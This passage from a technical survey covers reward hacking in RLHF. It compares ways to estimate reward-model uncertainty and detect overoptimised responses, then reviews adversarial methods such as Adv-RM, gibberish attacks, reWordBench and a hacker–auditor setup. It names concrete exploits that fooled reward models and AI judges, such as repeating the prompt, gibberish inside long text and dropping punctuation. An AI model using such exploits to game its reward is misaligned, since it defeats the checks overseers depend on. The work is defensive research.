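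$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Because the dropout comes just before the layer that predicts tokens, only that last layer has to run again for each mask.

Developers treat the spread as epistemic uncertainty, but its connection to the amount of data is loose. For a linear head with dropout rate $p$, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \theta_i^2 z_i^2$$

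The number of comparisons affects this formula only through the weights. In the two-feature example, suppose training gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of only 0.2, because the prior pulls a weight towards zero when few comparisons bear on it. With a dropout rate of 10%, the response (3, 0) has an uncertainty of 1.0 and (0, 3) has an uncertainty of 0.2, whereas the Bayesian head gave (0, 3) the higher uncertainty. Dropout in a trained language model is more complicated, since training with random masks changes the weights of the whole network, but the example shows why a large spread is not in itself evidence of missing data.

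### Models that predict a distribution of rewards

Instead of calculating uncertainty after training, a developer can train the network to output it. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give the network two heads, one for the mean reward $\mu$ and one for its standard deviation $\sigma$. To predict a choice between two responses, they average the Bradley-Terry probability over both distributions:

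$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sigmoid}(d)\big], \qquad d \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_1 - \mu_2,\ \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\big)$$

They estimate the average by drawing random values of $d$, and ordinary preference labels are enough to train both heads.

Suppose the chosen response has a mean reward one point below the rejected response's. With no spread in $d$, the model gives the observed choice a probability of 0.27. If $d$ has a standard deviation of 2, the probability rises to 0.35, so training increases $\sigma$. When the chosen response is one point ahead, the same spread lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.65, so training reduces $\sigma$. The predicted spread therefore grows where the model's predictions are often wrong.

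Those failures can come from noisy labels, which more data would not fix. *RewardUQ* therefore classes models that predict a mean and a variance as measuring aleatoric uncertainty. Sun and colleagues claim that their model captures both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the training objective supports *RewardUQ*'s classification. On a response unlike any in the comparisons, the same network that produced the score extrapolates $\sigma$, and nothing in the loss makes $\sigma$ larger there.

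Their uncertainty score is not $\sigma$ itself but the overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses. For two normal distributions the overlap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\; e^{-(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/(4v)}, \qquad v = \sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$$

It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. Sun and colleagues reason that a given spread matters less when the means are far apart.

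The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on four preference datasets, to test both kinds of uncertainty. The aleatoric test reversed a growing share of the training labels. The average overlap rose until half the labels were reversed, when the labels contain no information, and then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. The epistemic test compared ordinary chat with five datasets of mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, and the overlap was higher on all five. An ensemble of five reward models showed neither pattern clearly.

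The second test is weaker than it looks because it measured the average overlap among responses within each dataset. A model that gives all Chinese answers similar scores would appear uncertain about them even if $\sigma$ had not changed. The test also does not show that one strange response would stand out among familiar ones.

The definition also makes false high scores harder to detect. Suppose ordinary responses have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a suspicious response has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. The reward distributions of two ordinary responses overlap completely, but the suspicious response's overlap with them is only 0.31. The formula therefore assigns the suspicious response lower uncertainty than an ordinary one, even though its reward is much higher and much less certain.

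The method nevertheless did well in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and subtracted ten times the overlap from the mean reward. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with reference answers from GPT-4o.

| Reward | Step at which win rate peaked | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, mean score | 896 | 47.0% |
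| Five models, minimum score | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Mean reward minus overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The penalty delayed the decline, raised the peak, and worked better than subtracting a multiple of $\sigma$. Since overlap is low for extreme scores, part of the benefit may come from reshaping the reward rather than from steering the policy away from doubtful responses. When the weight was zero, the method performed much like a standard reward model, and when it was 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

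### From a distribution to a cautious reward

Hahami and colleagues derive what to do with a distribution of rewards once a developer has one. They imagine an adversary who replaces the estimated distribution $p$ with a less favourable one and pays a price of $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The worst average reward that the adversary can produce, with the price included, is

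$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is very large the adversary can change almost nothing, and the formula returns the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero it returns the lowest plausible reward, which for an ensemble is the minimum score. For a normal distribution it gives exactly

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The ensemble rules that Coste and colleagues tried (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) are therefore limits or special cases of one expression. The theory also gives a default weight for the variance penalty if the developer uses the same $\beta$ as in the KL penalty on the policy. Hahami and colleagues use one value for both for simplicity and note that the two values need not be equal.

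The default can impose a large penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the response (3, 0) from the two-feature example loses 0.45 points and the response (0, 3) loses 22.5. When the distribution is not normal, the shortcut can give a value lower than every score in the ensemble. Response B in the ensemble example had scores of 4.5, 0.8, 3.9, −0.5 and 4.3. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exact formula gives it 0.27, but the shortcut gives −1.61.

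A variance estimated from a few samples is also unreliable. For normally distributed scores, its relative error is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ with $K$ samples, which is 71% for an ensemble of five and 32% for twenty dropout masks. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because the rest of the distribution's shape is even harder to estimate from a few scores. The Bayesian linear head avoids sampling error because it calculates the variance directly and its approximate distribution is normal.

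The method depends on $\sigma$ measuring epistemic uncertainty. If $\sigma$ mostly reflects disagreement among labellers, the penalty steers the policy away from topics people disagree about, whether or not the scores there are wrong. Hahami and colleagues suggest improving calibration by training on labels that record each annotator's confidence, with a loss such as the Brier score (the squared error of a predicted probability). Their paper is entirely theoretical, so it does not show that the default weight works in training.

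### Energy scores

Novelty scores leave the reward's accuracy aside and measure whether a response looks like the data. The one that needs the least access comes from work on classifiers, where low outputs for every class suggest an unfamiliar input. LeVine and colleagues adapted it to reward models by putting the scores of two responses in place of the class outputs:

$$E = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

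A higher energy marks the prompt and responses as less familiar. LeVine and colleagues proposed this as a simple baseline because it needs only the scores. Other methods use the network's internal states or its training data, which a reward model's developers may not release.

The formula makes high-scoring responses look more familiar, which is the opposite of what is needed to detect suspicious high scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.31, while scores of 6 and 5 give −6.31, and lower energy means more familiar. An exploit that earns an extreme score will therefore look the most familiar. Bradley-Terry scores also have an arbitrary zero, so adding four points to every score for a prompt lowers the energy by four without changing any predicted preferences. The energy may still help detect inputs that lower all the rewards, as garbled text might, but it is badly suited to detecting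 responses that a policy has learned to write because they score high.

### Distance in the reward model's features

With access to the embedding, a developer can measure how far a response lies from a reference set, usually the starting policy's responses. Plain distance treats all features alike, although some vary far more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - m)}$$

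Here $m$ is the average embedding in the reference set and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose $m$ is zero, the two features are uncorrelated, and their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. A response with embedding (3, 0) then has a distance of 1.5, which is ordinary, while one with embedding (0, 3) has a distance of 6.

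The formula resembles the one for the Bayesian head, but $H$ is a sum over comparisons and $\Sigma$ is an average over responses. Quadrupling the number of comparisons of the same kind therefore roughly halves the Bayesian uncertainty but leaves the distance unchanged. The distance measures how unusual a response is, not whether the reward model has enough data to score it reliably.

If the trained policy answers questions about law and the reference responses are all about cooking, the distance will mostly reflect the difference in topic. The developer can avoid this by using the starting policy's responses to the same prompts as the reference set. The set must also contain more responses than there are features, or the developer cannot invert $\Sigma$ without further adjustments. Even with a careful reference set, the distance cannot separate harmful novelty from improvement, since a policy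 that learns to show its working will also move away from the starting policy's responses. A developer who has a collection of known exploits can reduce this ambiguity by training an auditor on the same internal features.

### InfoRM's cluster indicator

Ordinary embeddings carry a great deal of information that has nothing to do with preference. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train a reward model to discard it. Their network turns each prompt and response into a normal distribution over a set of latent features, draws a sample $s$ from that distribution, and calculates the reward from the sample. Training maximises

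$$\log \sigma\big(r(s_w) - r(s_l)\big) - \beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s \mid x, y_w)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s \mid x, y_l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big]\Big)$$

where $\beta$ now sets the price of information. A feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response costs nothing and says nothing about the response. If its mean moves to 2 for one response, the cost is 2 nats multiplied by $\beta$. The network therefore keeps a feature only if it helps to predict people's choices enough to justify the cost. This design is called an information bottleneck.

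Miao and colleagues noticed that the outputs of overoptimised policies formed outlying groups in this space. Their Cluster Separation Index measures the effect in three steps:

1. Group the trained policy's responses with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance, and find the centre of each group.
2. Measure the distance from each centre to the nearest response from the starting policy.
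3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the group and add up the results.

For example, if 100 responses form one group with a distance of 0.2, the index is 20. If five of them later form a separate group at a distance of 8, the index rises to $95 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 8 = 59$. The index grows with the number of responses, so a developer has to use the same number of responses at every checkpoint.

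When Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a standard reward model on questions from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It remained much lower when they used their own reward model, InfoRM. They calculated the index from InfoRM's features in both runs, so one bottleneck model can monitor a policy trained against a different reward model.

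To check what the outliers were, the researchers gave GPT-4 a list of known symptoms of overoptimisation: excessive caution, answers that miss the user's intent, and long stretches of repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the responses it flagged lay well outside the region of the starting policy's responses. This is evidence that the features separate these conspicuous failures, but weaker evidence that they separate exploits that GPT-4 would not recognise or that do not fit the list.

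The index appears to need the bottleneck. Miao and colleagues report only a weak link between outliers and overoptimised responses in reward models trained without one, and they advise against using the index with those models. They also acknowledge that calculating the index requires generating responses to a test set, and that the index lags. The jump in their run shows when a distant group had formed, which may be some time after quality began to fall. An average over a group can also miss a lone exploit, because DBSCAN treats isolated points as noise.

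The bottleneck also improved the rewards. In a gold-reward experiment with 1.4-billion-parameter proxies, the gold score fell late in training with a standard reward model but kept rising with InfoRM, even when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels. In a test with human preference data, GPT-4 compared answers to helpfulness questions from a policy trained with InfoRM and a policy trained with an ensemble. It preferred the InfoRM policy's answers in 43.1% of comparisons and the ensemble policy's in 23.8%. But a bottleneck removes only information that does not help predict the labels, so it would not remove a length bias in the labels.

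A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), replaces the groups with each response's Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses, measured in the bottleneck features. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploits had much larger distances and formed a distribution separate from both the starting policy's responses and the trained policy's normal ones. This distance suits a developer who has to flag particular responses, while the cluster index is better as an alarm for a whole run. The evidence still relies on GPT-4's judgement of what counts as an exploit.

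### How to read calibration and confidence metrics

Developers usually test uncertainty estimates on held-out comparisons. *RewardUQ* uses the estimate to put an interval around each score and calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Suppose one response scores 2 with a margin of 0.5 and the other scores 1 with a margin of 0.3. The prediction is confident because the bottom of the first interval, 1.5, is above the top of the second, 1.3. The plausible gap between the two scores ranges from 0.2 to 1.8, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a preference probability between 0.55 and 0.86.

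The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons in which the reward model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share in which it is confident and wrong. A good method has a high confident-true rate and a low confident-false rate, because a developer accepts only the confident scores without further checks.

*RewardUQ* also extends calibration error to the bounds on the predicted probability, adding an error only when the actual frequency of a choice falls outside them. This version cannot detect bounds that are too wide. A method that sets the bounds at 0 and 1 for every comparison gets a perfect score but is useless, so the bound error makes sense only alongside the confident-true rate.

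To rank methods, the framework combines the two confidence rates and overall accuracy $a$ in one formula:

$$\frac{\text{confident-true rate}}{a + 0.2\,(1-a)} - \frac{\text{confident-false rate}}{(1-a) + 0.2\,a}$$

Suppose a reward model with 80% accuracy is confident and right on 40% of comparisons, and confident and wrong on 4%. Its confident predictions are right 91% of the time, a useful gain over 80%, and its ranking score is 0.37. If the developer shrinks every uncertainty interval to zero width, the model becomes confident in all its predictions, with 80% right and 20% wrong, and the ranking score rises to 0.40. The score can therefore be higher with no uncertainty estimate than with a cautious one. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem by first rejecting settings with poor calibration, and acknowledges that its score involves trade-offs. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false high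 scores should look directly at the rate of confident wrong predictions.

### What RewardUQ found

The researchers compared four methods: 20 small network heads on a shared embedding, 8 LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 masks, and the Bayesian linear head. They trained each on three preference datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (about 273,000), and evaluated them on RewardBench. The starting models were Qwen 3, a general language model, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, which is Qwen 3 trained further on about 26 million preference pairs, in sizes up to 8 billion. The researchers tested adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because those methods took more computation.

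No method was consistently best. The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings but did worse than the small network heads on UltraFeedback. The methods also differed little in calibration. In the two models examined most closely, all four had calibration errors below 0.1 and bound errors below 0.01, except at the largest size, where the bound error of the small network heads rose sharply when they started from the general model.

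The starting model made a much larger difference. Models already tuned for reward modelling had higher accuracy and higher confident-true rates than general ones. The Bayesian head and the small network heads gained most because they keep the embedding fixed and can use only the features it already contains. With a general starting model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the network during training. Most earlier work started from general models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that much of it would have had better results with tuned ones. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their overconfidence.

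For a developer with a good reward model and its training comparisons, the Bayesian linear head is a reasonable first choice because it is among the best in these tests and adds little computation to scoring. If the embedding comes from someone else's reward model, however, the matrix $H$ reflects only the comparisons used to fit the new head, not the millions that shaped the embedding or any bias it learned from them.

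*RewardUQ* deliberately left out reinforcement learning, to study the quality of the uncertainty estimates apart from the many other influences on a training run. Its results therefore show which methods give appropriate uncertainty estimates for benchmark comparisons, but not whether any of them detects exploits. Benchmark responses have not been optimised against the reward model being tested, so few are likely to trigger the errors that a policy would find.

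### Good calibration with weak epistemic estimates

An earlier experiment shows how calibration can mislead. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles on the OpenAI summarisation comparisons, starting from language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They built each member from the same pretrained network with a new random final layer, and trained it on a random half of the comparisons, each given double weight. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, so when the predicted chance that people would prefer a summary was 70%, they preferred it about 70% of the time.

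Gleave and Irving used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, each time picking the most informative of 16 candidates. Accuracy was no better than when they chose the comparisons at random. This suggests that disagreement between the ensemble's members did not show where the reward model lacked data, since labelling those cases first should have improved accuracy faster.

This could have meant that disagreement was uninformative or that all the comparisons were about equally useful. To find out, they trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities and trained new ensembles on a subset. Since they knew the correct probability for every comparison, they could measure the ensemble's error without confusing it with label noise. The rank correlation between disagreement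 and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in the error ranks.

A model's overall probabilities can be well calibrated because it has learned how often people disagree (aleatoric uncertainty). This calibration does little to identify which predictions suffer from a lack of data. In this dataset, label noise varied widely between comparisons and may have obscured differences in the uncertainty that more data would reduce.

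Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained network. Fine-tuning works with few labels because it stays close to what the network already represents, and this also limits how much the members can differ. Gleave and Irving did not test this explanation, but it fits Eisenstein and colleagues' later finding that varying the pretraining seed worked better than varying only the fine-tuning seed.

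Their experiment covers one fairly narrow task and does not test an optimised policy. Bukharin and colleagues' results on adversarial responses suggest that a weak correlation on ordinary summaries does not rule out a useful signal on exploits. A developer therefore cannot infer how well the signal works on one from how well it works on the other.

### Testing a score on optimised responses

The most relevant test uses responses from a policy that has trained against the reward model. The developer takes several checkpoints, including some saved after an independent measure of quality began to fall, and collects the responses that the reward model scored highest. People or a trusted check then separate the exploits from the good answers. A useful uncertainty or novelty score should be higher for the exploits than for good answers with similar reward scores.

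Suppose the 500 highest-scoring responses include 50 exploits. A threshold set in advance flags 30 of the exploits and 23 of the 450 good answers. About 57% of the flagged responses are exploits, compared with 10% of the whole group, so the score greatly helps a reviewer. The developer should also look at what the 20 unflagged exploits have in common, because they may share a bias for which the reward model had plenty of consistent data.

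The comparison should include simpler measures, such as response length, the proxy score and the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the current and starting policies. If most of the exploits are very long, a limit on length might flag the same 30, and the uncertainty score would add nothing. Testing on new languages or topics, as Sun and colleagues did, is a useful check that a score responds to unfamiliar text. It cannot replace the test on optimised responses, because optimisation moves a policy towards whatever the reward model overrates rather than towards Japanese or legal questions at random.

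## Training an adversary to find false high scores

Before the main training run, a developer can train an adversarial policy to write responses that the reward model overrates. This policy can produce hundreds of these exploits, which the developer can use to test a warning signal or add to the reward model's training comparisons. Exploits collected during the main run come later, because the policy doesn't write them often until the reward model has rewarded them. Sampling from the starting policy avoids this delay but easily misses rare exploits.

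An adversary needs evidence, besides the score, that a response is bad. Otherwise it is an ordinary policy, which finds good responses as well as exploits. The evidence can come from people, a second reward model or the way the adversary constructs the response, and its source limits which exploits the adversary can find.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested using adversarial training to find cases where a reward model and human annotators disagree. They did not build such a system, and they warned that resistance to adversarial examples would solve only part of the problem. Leike and colleagues later pointed out that an agent acting in an environment cannot give the reward model arbitrary inputs, because it first has to bring about the situation that produces them. A language model has more freedom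 because the text it writes is the reward model's input.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, put a version of the idea into practice. Their method, ReQueST, learns how an environment behaves and then constructs a hypothetical rollout $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $J$ estimates how useful a label for the rollout would be, and $p(\tau)$ is the rollout's probability under the learned model of the environment. A larger $\lambda$ keeps rollouts more realistic. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model trains on the labels.

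With one version of $J$, the method maximises the predicted reward, so the user sees the rollouts that the reward model currently scores highest. With other versions, it searches for rollouts on which an ensemble disagrees, rollouts with a low predicted reward, or rollouts unlike any that the user has labelled.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simple navigation task with a goal and a trap. In the first demonstrations, moving up and to the right led to the goal, and the reward model wrongly extrapolated that going further that way was also good. The first reward-maximising queries landed in the upper right corner, where "neutral" labels corrected the error. The finished reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent that used it never entered the trap. When the labels came only from behaviour in the training environment, where the agent rarely went near the trap, the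 resulting agents failed 75% of the time.

The conditions for this demonstration were favourable, because a program did the labelling and the researchers designed the task so that unrealistic queries would help. Leaving out the reward-maximising queries did not worsen the navigation results as long as the other kinds remained. In a car-racing game, realistic rollouts worked best. Unrealistic rollouts can be hard for a person to interpret, and strange text would pose the same problem.

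*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) extended ReQueST to three-dimensional environments and human feedback. Training involved about a tenth as many unsafe actions as reinforcement learning typically requires. This result is evidence that ReQueST works with real people, but mainly for avoiding accidents during training rather than for finding exploits.

### Setting one reward model against another

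Bukharin and colleagues replaced the human annotator with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, looks for responses that the target reward model scores well and the second reward model scores badly. Simply maximising the difference between the scores would not be enough, because both models might like a response and disagree only about how much. The adversary's reward therefore gives the second score more weight:

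$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the target's normalised score and $r_2$ is the second model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried setting $\lambda$ to 8, 10 and 12. They list $C$ as −25, which would turn the deduction into a bonus, so they presumably meant a deduction of 25 points.

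The table gives some examples with $\lambda = 10$, $C = 25$ and a threshold of 0.

| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Difference | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target finds it acceptable | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Both like it, the target much more | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Below the threshold | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 | −25.5 |
| Both overrate it equally | 3 | 3 | 0 | −27 |

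An adversary that maximised the plain difference would prefer the second response, which may well be good. The weighted reward favours the first.

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the adversary with reinforcement learning, starting from an ordinary chat model, and save the responses it writes along the way.
2. Keep a response only if the target scores it above the threshold and its weighted difference, $r_1 - \lambda r_2$, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting policy's average.
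3. Pair each remaining response with one of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, choosing one that the target scores above average. Mark the starting policy's response as the better of the two.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model and repeat. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked.

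Nobody checks the labels in the third step. The method assumes that a response with such a large weighted difference is worse than an ordinary one, so if an attack finds a response that isn't worse, the training data will include a wrong label.

### What the attacks found

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models near the top of the RewardBench ranking. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response above another response to the same prompt but a judge preferred the other one. Four annotators judged about 50 pairs for each method, without knowing which method had produced which response. The table compares the adversary with a policy that the researchers trained against a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

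| Target reward model | Adversary, human judges | Adversary, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adversary, Llama 405B as judge | Overtrained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The samples are small, so fifty successes out of fifty are compatible with a true rate of about 94%, and the other two human results have standard errors of 5 to 6 points. But the gap between the adversary and the overtrained policy is far too large to be due to chance. In a separate experiment with a gold reward model, the overtrained policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

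Llama 405B, used as a judge, detected far fewer of the successful attacks on Llama-Nemotron than people did. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial responses may fool an AI judge as well as the reward model. Both models here come from the Llama family, which may be why they made similar mistakes, but one case cannot establish that.

Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. The annotators' task was easy because a person would notice any of these flaws at once.

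The experiment with the gold reward model shows which parts of the method matter. Its test was stricter: a response succeeded only if it scored above the starting policy's average on the target model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below that policy's average on the gold model. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts. Removing the filter lowered this to 73%. The rate was 16% in a version that gave both reward models equal weight and zero in a version without the reward threshold.

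In that experiment, the target gave adversarial and ordinary responses similar scores. With $\lambda$ around 10, lowering the second model's score by a point increases the adversary's reward about ten times as much as raising the target's score by a point. The adversary therefore finds bad responses to which the target gives acceptable scores, though not necessarily its highest ones. A policy in ordinary training might never exploit some of these weaknesses, because better responses score just as well.

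### Retraining on the exploits

To test the retrained reward models on real preference data, Bukharin and colleagues used them to train 8-billion-parameter policies and had AI judges and a larger reward model assess the results. The policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model (three times, according to the paper's introduction). In the synthetic experiment, adversarial training raised the peak gold score only slightly but mostly prevented the decline that followed, so it would help a developer who already stops training at the right point much less than one who cannot tell where that point is.

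Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%. It rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on the harder chat questions and fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on the easier ones. These scores alone would have given little reason to expect different results from training with the two reward models.

The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF. Each round takes 192 GPU-hours to train the adversary and 32 to train a new reward model, as much in total as a complete conventional run. A developer who uses the same reward model for several policies only has to do this extra computation once.

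Results were best with about 1,000 adversarial examples. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adding more caused overfitting because the examples were too similar. A simpler method, which adds comparisons with random responses to other prompts, was a strong competitor, although training with it was less stable. The researchers suggest combining the two methods.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) provides separate evidence that adversarial training helps. It trained reward models with several kinds of adversarial training combined, then used them in RLHF. The resulting policies had lower KL divergence per token than policies trained with the ordinary reward model, and an AI judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training reduced the divergence further, but the judge's preferences did not differ significantly between medium and high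 strength.

### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM cannot find exploits that both reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Its objective even steers the adversary away from them. In the last row of the earlier table, a response that both models score at 3 gets a reward of −27, which is lower than the reward for a response below the threshold. If both models learned from labels that favour long, flattering answers, the adversary will avoid writing them, and retraining will leave the bias in place.

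The choice of the second reward model determines what the attack can find. Bukharin and colleagues attacked the Skywork model using a second model from NVIDIA, and every attack succeeded. They used other NVIDIA models to attack the two NVIDIA models, and the success rates were lower. The targets also differed in size and training, so this is at most a hint that a second model from a different developer works better. When an attack stops working after two rounds, the target's remaining errors may be ones that the second model shares.

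Another option is to use responses that are known to be bad, such as gibberish, which removes the need for a second reward model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), the attacker writes a sequence of tokens, and a fixed random permutation turns it into gibberish before the reward model scores it. At first the gibberish had an average score of −18.15, and only 1.125% of it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After reinforcement learning, its average was 43.78, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers, and every response in the final evaluation outscored GPT-5's answer.

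*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies a similar method to reward models that judge individual steps of reasoning. A generator is trained to alter correct steps so that they are wrong but the reward model still accepts them. The rewards for both the generator and the reward model depend on whether the altered step is actually valid, so the generator gains nothing from harmless changes.

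These attacks can reveal errors that every available reward model shares, but only on the kinds of flawed responses that the developer knows how to construct. Developers can easily produce gibberish or a wrong step in a calculation, but subtly over-agreeable advice is much harder to produce reliably, because someone has to decide when agreement becomes flattery.

### Hand-made transformations

A developer can also test a reward model without training an adversary. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the comparisons in RewardBench, each designed to keep the better response better. Some add quotation marks or typos, some paraphrase the text, and others put misleading comments into code. The researchers tested ten leading reward models, including three that generate a judgement in words. Models of all types and sizes lost accuracy, and some did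 worse than chance.

One transformation exposed a flaw in RewardBench. In every mathematics comparison, the correct response has its answer in a box and the incorrect one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Among the seven conventional reward models, the one with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

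The transformations are the same for every reward model, so they allow direct comparisons between models, which separately trained adversaries do not. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used them to compare its own reward models with others. They also require no reinforcement learning, and each failure is easy to interpret. But someone has to think of each weakness beforehand, and Wu and colleagues expect attacks trained against a particular model to be more effective.

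Small edits to a good response rarely make it bad enough to count as an exploit. Bukharin and colleagues tried an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, generating many versions and keeping those that changed the score most. In the synthetic experiment, it succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the ordinary criterion and on none under the strict one. Adv-RM succeeded on every prompt under both criteria. Small edits are better suited to measuring how easily irrelevant changes affect a reward model than to finding the worst response it would reward.

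Wu and colleagues also used paraphrases to train more robust reward models. For a response $y$ with a human rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, they minimised

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

With $\alpha = 10$, a half-point difference between the two versions adds 2.5 to the loss, as much as a 1.6-point error in the predicted rating. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary reward model and one trained with this penalty.

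| RewardBench category | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, transformed | With penalty, original text | With penalty, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat questions | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original benchmark in every category but raised it on transformed text in every category except safety. Most of the transformations were not paraphrases, so the reward model also became more robust to kinds of changes that were absent from its training. Despite its lower accuracy on the original benchmark, the more robust reward model led to policy outputs that an AI judge preferred in up to 59% of cases.

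### A hacker and an auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary to train a detector instead of a new reward model. In this method (ARA), the adversary is a policy called the hacker, which looks for exploits in a frozen reward model. The detector is a small neural network called the auditor. It reads the reward model's embedding of each response and estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuinely good, without needing a second reward model.

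The auditor's examples of good responses are preferred responses from the original comparisons, which the researchers also checked against a measure of success for the task. Its examples of exploits come from the hacker. Some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so the researchers choose among them with two measures. Let $z_w$, $z_l$ and $z_h$ be the embeddings of the preferred response, the rejected response and the hacker's response to the same prompt, and $r_w$, $r_l$ and $r_h$ their scores. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero,

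$$C = \cos\big(z_h - z_l,\; z_w - z_l\big), \qquad G = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r_h - r_w}{|r_w - r_l|}\right), \qquad S = (1-C)\,G$$

$G$ measures how far the hacker's score exceeds the preferred response's. $C$ is close to 1 if the hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. Suppose the preferred response scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the hacker's 4, so $G$ is 2. The selection score $S$ is then 0.2 if $C$ is 0.9, and 1.6 if $C$ is 0.2. The researchers treat responses with a high $S$ as exploits because they score much higher than the preferred response without resembling what people preferred. A real improvement of an unfamiliar kind could also have a high $S$.

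The hacker's reward is the proxy score plus $0.5 \log A$, where $A$ is the auditor's confidence that the response is genuine, with a KL penalty to keep the text plausible. The log term subtracts 0.05 points when the auditor is 90% confident and 1.15 points when it is 10% confident, so the hacker learns to find exploits that the auditor misses. After a short warm-up, the auditor updates only when the hacker is fooling it, and a store of 1,000 earlier exploits keeps it from forgetting them.

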